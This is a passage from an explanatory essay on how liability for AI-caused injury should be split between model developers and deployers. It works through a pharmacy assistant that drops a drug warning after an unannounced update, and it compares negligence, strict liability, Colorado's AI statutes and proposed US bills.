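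Timing can also leave a loss uninsured. Many professional and technology policies are *claims-made*, which means they cover claims made during the policy period, even if the injury happened earlier. If the customer takes two years to sue and the chain has cancelled its AI policy by then, that policy may not cover the claim.

Suppose the chain does have suitable liability cover, with an excess of £25,000. The insurer pays £185,000 of the £210,000 in compensation and legal costs. The chain bears the excess, the £10,000 for repairs and the £40,000 in lost profit, a total of £75,000. The insurer can then pursue the developer in the chain's name, but it acquires only the chain's rights, so the £18,000 cap still applies.

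## How should responsibility be divided between developer and deployer?

If an unannounced update injures a customer, the pharmacy chain and its insurer can recover at most £18,000 from the developer. That limit comes from a contract, and legislators could replace it with a different rule. Choosing a rule is difficult because each company has only part of what is needed to prevent the injury. The developer can change the model but does not know how the chain uses it. The chain knows how it uses the model and can limit that use, but cannot change the model itself.

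### Control, knowledge, prevention and money

The most natural principle is that whoever controls a risk should answer for it. Under that principle, the two companies would both be responsible here, because the developer controlled the update and the chain controlled the choice of an alias, the tests and whether a fixed rule displayed the warning.

Knowledge doesn't settle which company is responsible either. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if one party has knowledge and control at the same time. Neither company had both before the injury. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm at the end of a supply chain may not know of a risk: its suppliers keep the risk confidential, they haven't noticed it themselves, or it arises only when several parts work together. Forcing developers to share what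 they know would help only with the first. The failure in the pharmacy case may well have come from a combination of parts, since the new version might have given the warning reliably under differently worded instructions.

A third principle, made famous by Guido Calabresi in 1970, puts the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose 500 of the developer's customers run health services. The developer could test a new version on common drug interactions once for £5,000, while 500 separate tests at £300 each would cost £150,000. This is a reason to hold the developer liable, but its test would not include the chain's own instructions. Announcing the update would cost the developer almost nothing, but it would help prevent the injury only if the chain acted on it. The cheapest way to prevent the injury therefore requires both companies to act, and making one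 of them pay for everything gives the other less reason to do its part.

A customer that spends £18,000 a year has to accept the developer's standard terms, so it can't negotiate a contract that corrects a bad liability rule. If it could negotiate, a chain that had to bear the loss would pay the developer for a promise of notice, as long as the promise cost less than the injuries it prevented.

Ability to pay is the weakest guide to blame. A large developer can pay a hospital bill more easily than a small pharmacy chain that deploys its model, but a national bank may deploy a model trained by a few volunteers. Much of the conflict between the principles disappears if the law decides separately who must compensate the victim and which company bears the cost afterwards. Ability to pay affects whether the victim gets any money at all, so it is a good reason to let the victim claim from either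 company. The companies' shares of the bill are better based on control, knowledge and the cost of prevention.

Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation rather than compensation, would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated firm that uses the AI remaining primarily responsible. Their list leaves open which factor should prevail when two point to different companies, as they do here.

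### Negligence or strict liability for the developer?

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding developers of general-purpose models liable. Earlier scholars mostly preferred other rules, but many were writing about narrow systems such as those in self-driving cars. A general-purpose model can answer a history question and then act as an agent with access to a bank account. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is flexible enough for such a product and accounts better for benefits that go to people other than the developer.

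Suppose an assistant earns its supplier £30,000 a year and gives its users another £25,000 of benefit that the supplier cannot charge for, but causes £40,000 of injuries even after every reasonable precaution. Overall, people are £15,000 better off. If the supplier is strictly liable for all the injuries, it loses £10,000 a year and withdraws the assistant. If it is liable only for negligence, it pays for none of them, because it took every reasonable precaution, and it keeps the assistant running.

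The same example supports strict liability if the users' benefit is only £5,000. The assistant then does £5,000 more harm than good, but under a negligence rule the supplier would still keep it running, because a supplier that takes care has no financial reason to consider withdrawing it. Economists call this the problem of activity levels, and it is probably the best argument against relying on negligence alone.

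Strict liability has other advantages. A court does not have to decide whether a training method was careless, which is hard when the developer has most of the evidence and expertise. The developer also has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, since it pays for the injuries they would prevent. And if nobody was careless, it seems fairer for the company that profits from the model to bear the loss than for the injured person to bear it.

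Ramakrishnan cites two scholars who defend strict liability. Renee Henson would apply it to catastrophic harm from AI by treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers blasting with explosives. Gabriel Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages. The comparison with explosives fits a model that could help someone build a weapon better than it fits one that omits a sentence about ibuprofen.

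To answer part of the criticism, Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. First, courts would recognise a wider duty of care, covering economic and emotional injury, when a model's behaviour resembles a serious wrong by a person. Second, they would adopt a *malfunction doctrine*, which would let a claimant put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect. The doctrine would cover an agent that emptied a customer's bank account, but it is less clear that it would cover a general-purpose model that left a drug warning out of an otherwise accurate answer.

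Neither change stops liability from discouraging developers from investigating and disclosing risks, a problem Ramakrishnan considers inherent in liability. A developer that tests whether its new version drops medical warnings creates a record that a claimant may later use in court. Negligence may make this worse, because knowledge of a risk helps to prove carelessness, but the same record could help to prove a defect under strict liability. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

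### Colorado's first law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which became law in May 2024, was meant to prevent harm. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, such as when a hiring tool unlawfully disfavours older applicants. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year. The law addressed changes to a system directly by requiring another assessment within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification.

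None of those duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis called for amendments when he signed the bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and the legislature later postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists six constitutional claims, including one that the law violated freedom of speech. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the duty to prevent discrimination was discriminatory.

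Senators introduced a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 1 May, and the final Senate vote on 12 May was 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The replacement omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, 2026).

### What replaced it

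The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about people's access to jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. A Denver retailer that ranks job applicants with a vendor's tool would be a deployer, and the vendor would be a developer.

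The vendor must notify the retailer of any *material update* within a reasonable time. A new version, patch or change of default settings counts as one if the vendor knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect the tool's results in a way relevant to its intended use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes do not count unless they have such an effect. Public release notes are enough only if the vendor also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. Both companies must keep compliance records for three years, and the vendor's must include version identifiers and changelogs.

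This is close to the notice that the pharmacy chain never received. But "within a reasonable time" does not require advance notice, so the vendor could update the tool on Monday and announce it on Friday, after the retailer had rejected people.

The duty may also not cover the company that trained the model. The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for such decisions, and not if someone built the component into the tool without the maker's actual knowledge. A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of unknown customers could therefore replace the model inside the hiring tool without having to notify anyone. The attorney general's draft rules partly address longer supply chains. According to Byte Back (2026), the August draft requires a "midstream developer" that builds another firm's covered technology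 into its own product to make reasonable efforts to obtain that firm's documentation and pass it on. This requirement would not apply if the general-purpose model is not covered technology.

Suppose the updated tool ranks applicants over 50 lower, and one of them sues for unlawful discrimination. The court has to divide responsibility between the retailer and the vendor according to their *relative fault*. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the retailer used the tool as the vendor intended, documented or marketed it. A contract clause is void if it makes either company cover the other's liability for the other's own part in the discrimination. The companies may still buy insurance.

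These rules would not help a pharmacy customer in Denver. The allocation of fault and the ban on indemnities apply only to discrimination claims. The statute excludes a chatbot that only gives information, if nobody markets or intends it for covered decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. It also largely exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, which usually include pharmacies. It does not change product liability law.

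### The lawsuit and the rules

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, may be unable to enforce the new law for some time. Under an agreement that a federal magistrate judge approved in the xAI case on 27 April, he cannot start an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. This covers both the old law and any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has until 28 days after the final rules are adopted to request the injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine gave 11 June as the deadline, but the actual date depends on when the rules are adopted. The docket listed no such request when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse updated it on 16 November.

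If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI can wait until 28 January to file, and the judge may then take weeks or months to decide. Read literally, the order protects a vendor that hides a material update in January 2027 even if the state later wins the case. The order binds only the attorney general, so it does not appear to stop a rejected applicant from bringing a discrimination claim and relying on the new division of fault.

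Weiser published draft rules on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the duties to take effect at least twelve months after the rules are final. Weiser has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that such a statement is not binding. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date. Davis Polk says that date depends on the rules being ready, but the statute contains no such condition.

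### When one company cannot pay

Dividing liability by fault can leave victims short when one defendant cannot pay. Suppose the rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the retailer 30%. If each pays only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, as in the EU's Product Liability Directive, the retailer would have to pay the full $100,000 and could not recover the vendor's $70,000 share. Colorado's new law does not expand joint liability beyond what existing law allows, and for most injuries the state already limits each defendant to its own share.

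The two rules differ on who bears the risk that a company becomes insolvent. The retailer is better placed to bear that risk than an applicant, who has no say in which vendor it picks. The retailer can check a vendor's finances, ask for proof of insurance or choose another vendor. Joint liability also means the victim doesn't have to prove which company caused which part of the harm. This is particularly useful with a hosted model, where the evidence may consist of the developer's deployment records and the deployer's logs.

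The main disadvantage of joint liability is that a company with 5% of the fault may pay all the damages. A small firm could go out of business because a much larger one made a bad update and then went bankrupt. Some American states compromise. Texas, for example, generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. Under that rule the retailer would pay $30,000, and the applicant would again bear the loss from the vendor's bankruptcy.

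### A model bill and a federal one

The Future of Life Institute, which reviewed developers' contracts in 2023, has drafted a law for American states to adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) would treat the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning close enough to it for the law to hold them responsible. A company that paid could recover contributions from the others, based on each company's causal role, part in the defect, access to information and closeness to the harm.

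A developer would avoid being treated as the manufacturer only if it proved that someone else had made a *substantial alteration* to the model. The alteration must have changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen "at the time of release or last update", and it must be the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning, prompts and document retrieval never count, and neither does a change that the developer should have known its release would make possible.

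A developer would rarely succeed in arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm. Researchers have published evidence that training a model on insecure code can make it give violent advice, so a developer can hardly call such side effects unforeseeable now. Each update also resets the date at which the court assesses what the developer could foresee. The developer's liability is deliberately broad. Tsalidis argues that developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe. But a developer often cannot see the 5,000 conversations on which a customer trained its assistant, or find out why the customer chose them. It would then have to rely on claiming a contribution from the customer, which is worth little if the customer is insolvent.

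In deciding whether a model was defective under the bill, a court would consider whether the developer retested it after a material capability enhancement, fine-tuning or a change in its deployment. The court could also find the model defective if the developer failed to warn deployers of a risk it knew or should have known about. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

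The bill would void any contract that made a deployer indemnify the developer for liability under it. Unlike Colorado's ban, this one protects only deployers, so a deployer with enough bargaining power could still make the developer cover the deployer's mistakes. One-sided protection may suit a pharmacy chain facing a much larger supplier, but it is harder to justify when the deployer is a national bank.

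The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would also treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. A deployer would be liable as a developer mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. In the pharmacy case, the chain would generally not be liable as a developer if it had bought a finished assistant and never retested it, although the victim could still have a negligence claim. A year later, senators from both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They were concerned about misuse, particularly cyberattacks by AI agents, rather than ordinary errors after an update.

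### When should an update require notice or new tests?

Liability rules work better if everyone knows when a developer has to speak up. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a marked change in what the model refuses, a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
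| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts, or in how often outputs follow a required format | Updated documentation |
| Component | A changed system prompt, safety filter, routing policy, search component or computing budget | Logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The triggers were written for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, where the Commission's one-third threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not cover many changes around the model. The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it requires no measurement. If the developer has edited the safety filter, it reports the edit.

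None of the triggers would reliably have revealed the pharmacy's problem. Suppose the fixed set has 10,000 prompts, of which 20 concern dangerous combinations of medicines. If the warning rate on those 20 falls from 99% to 80%, that adds about four failures, far too few to noticeably change the average across the whole set. A new model version would probably change enough other answers to trigger a documentation update, so the pharmacy chain would learn that something had changed, but it would still have to run its own tests on warfarin questions.

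Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. Running 10,000 prompts at 3 cents each costs $300, which is trivial for a large developer. Full re-evaluations cost far more, because experts have to design the tests and interpret the results, but only the capability trigger requires them. Abraham and Bucknall also note that aircraft, drug and medical device makers already work under rules on disclosing changes and retesting. Those products change less often than a hosted model, so the comparison supports the principle more than any particular timetable.

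Vagueness is a more difficult objection. Colorado's "material update" leaves the developer to judge what is material, and a developer that expects trouble may judge in its own favour. A numerical threshold is clearer, but developers can learn to pass the fixed prompts while the model's behaviour changes in ways those prompts don't test. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, and they accept that this would reduce gaming without ending it. Their thresholds are only illustrations. A sensible law could combine the two approaches by listing components that always require notice and adding a general duty to give notice of anything else the developer should know is important.

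The strongest objection to requiring advance notice is that it could delay safety fixes. If a model has started giving instructions for making a poison, the fix should not wait 30 days for customers to run tests. The law could let a developer make urgent repairs immediately and announce them within a day or so. In this case, the developer could disclose that the filter for chemistry questions had become stricter without explaining how to get around it. Customers need to know even about good fixes, because a stricter filter might also block a pharmacist's legitimate question about an overdose.

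Developers could also send too many notices. A developer that reported every change to how it routes requests might send several a day, and deployers would then miss important ones, such as a notice about a change to medical answers. Grading notices by likely effect would help, but it would give the developer back some of the discretion that the triggers for notice are meant to remove.

### Four causes of the same injury

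The customer on warfarin sees the same missing warning whether the cause was an undisclosed update, an announced update that the chain did not test, the chain's own fine-tuning or chance. The current and proposed rules treat the causes differently:

| Cause | Negligence | Product Liability Directive | Future of Life Institute's model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed update | Chain, if it should have pinned or monitored the model; developer only if it owed a duty | Chain; also the developer if the model was defective | Developer, if the model was defective; also the chain if its conduct was a proximate cause |
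| Announced update, not tested | Chain | Chain; also the developer if the model was defective | The same companies, but the chain should bear more in the end |
| Chain's own fine-tuning | Chain, if its tests were inadequate | Chain; the developer has a good defence | Chain; the developer is still the manufacturer, because routine fine-tuning is no defence |
| Random variation at a known rate | Chain, if it omitted a reasonable safeguard; otherwise nobody | Chain, if the rate is higher than people are entitled to expect | Depends on whether the known rate makes the model defective |

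Colorado's new statute is missing from the table because it would not apply to any of these cases.

If the developer updated the model without disclosing it and the chain had pinned a snapshot, the developer should bear most of the final cost, because the chain had taken the obvious step to avoid surprises. If the chain had used an alias that the documentation described as moving, it accepted some of the risk, and an even split might be reasonable. In either case, the customer should be able to collect the full amount from one company, leaving the developer and the chain to resolve any dispute over version histories between themselves.

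An announcement should shift most of the cost to the chain, but only if the chain had enough time to test the new version and could still use the old one. The developer should still pay a substantial share if its own tests had shown that the new version gave fewer medical warnings and its notice mentioned only "general improvements", because the notice left out the one fact the chain needed.

Responsibility is easier to divide when the chain fine-tuned the model itself. The chain chose the training data, could compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and decided to release the result. The developer should contribute only if it knew that its fine-tuning service tended to weaken safety warnings and did not tell its customers. The model bill protects the victim well in this case, because the victim can still sue a solvent developer, but its rules on contribution should leave most of the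 cost with the chain.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when behaviour varies at random. Suppose the developer has published an omission rate of 1%, the chain's tests confirm it, and 1,000 customers a year ask about warfarin and painkillers. About ten of them get no warning. If one in 200 of those has a serious bleed that costs £50,000, the expected loss is £2,500 a year, or one injury every twenty years. A fixed rule that displays the warning would probably cost less than the expected loss over the life of the assistant, so a chain without one looks careless.

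If the chain had installed such a rule and it failed once despite all reasonable care, only strict liability could make the chain pay. Strict liability seems better here than leaving the customer with the whole loss. The chain offered the assistant knowing that it would sometimes fail, and can insure against an injury every twenty years. The customer asked about a sore back without knowing the risk.
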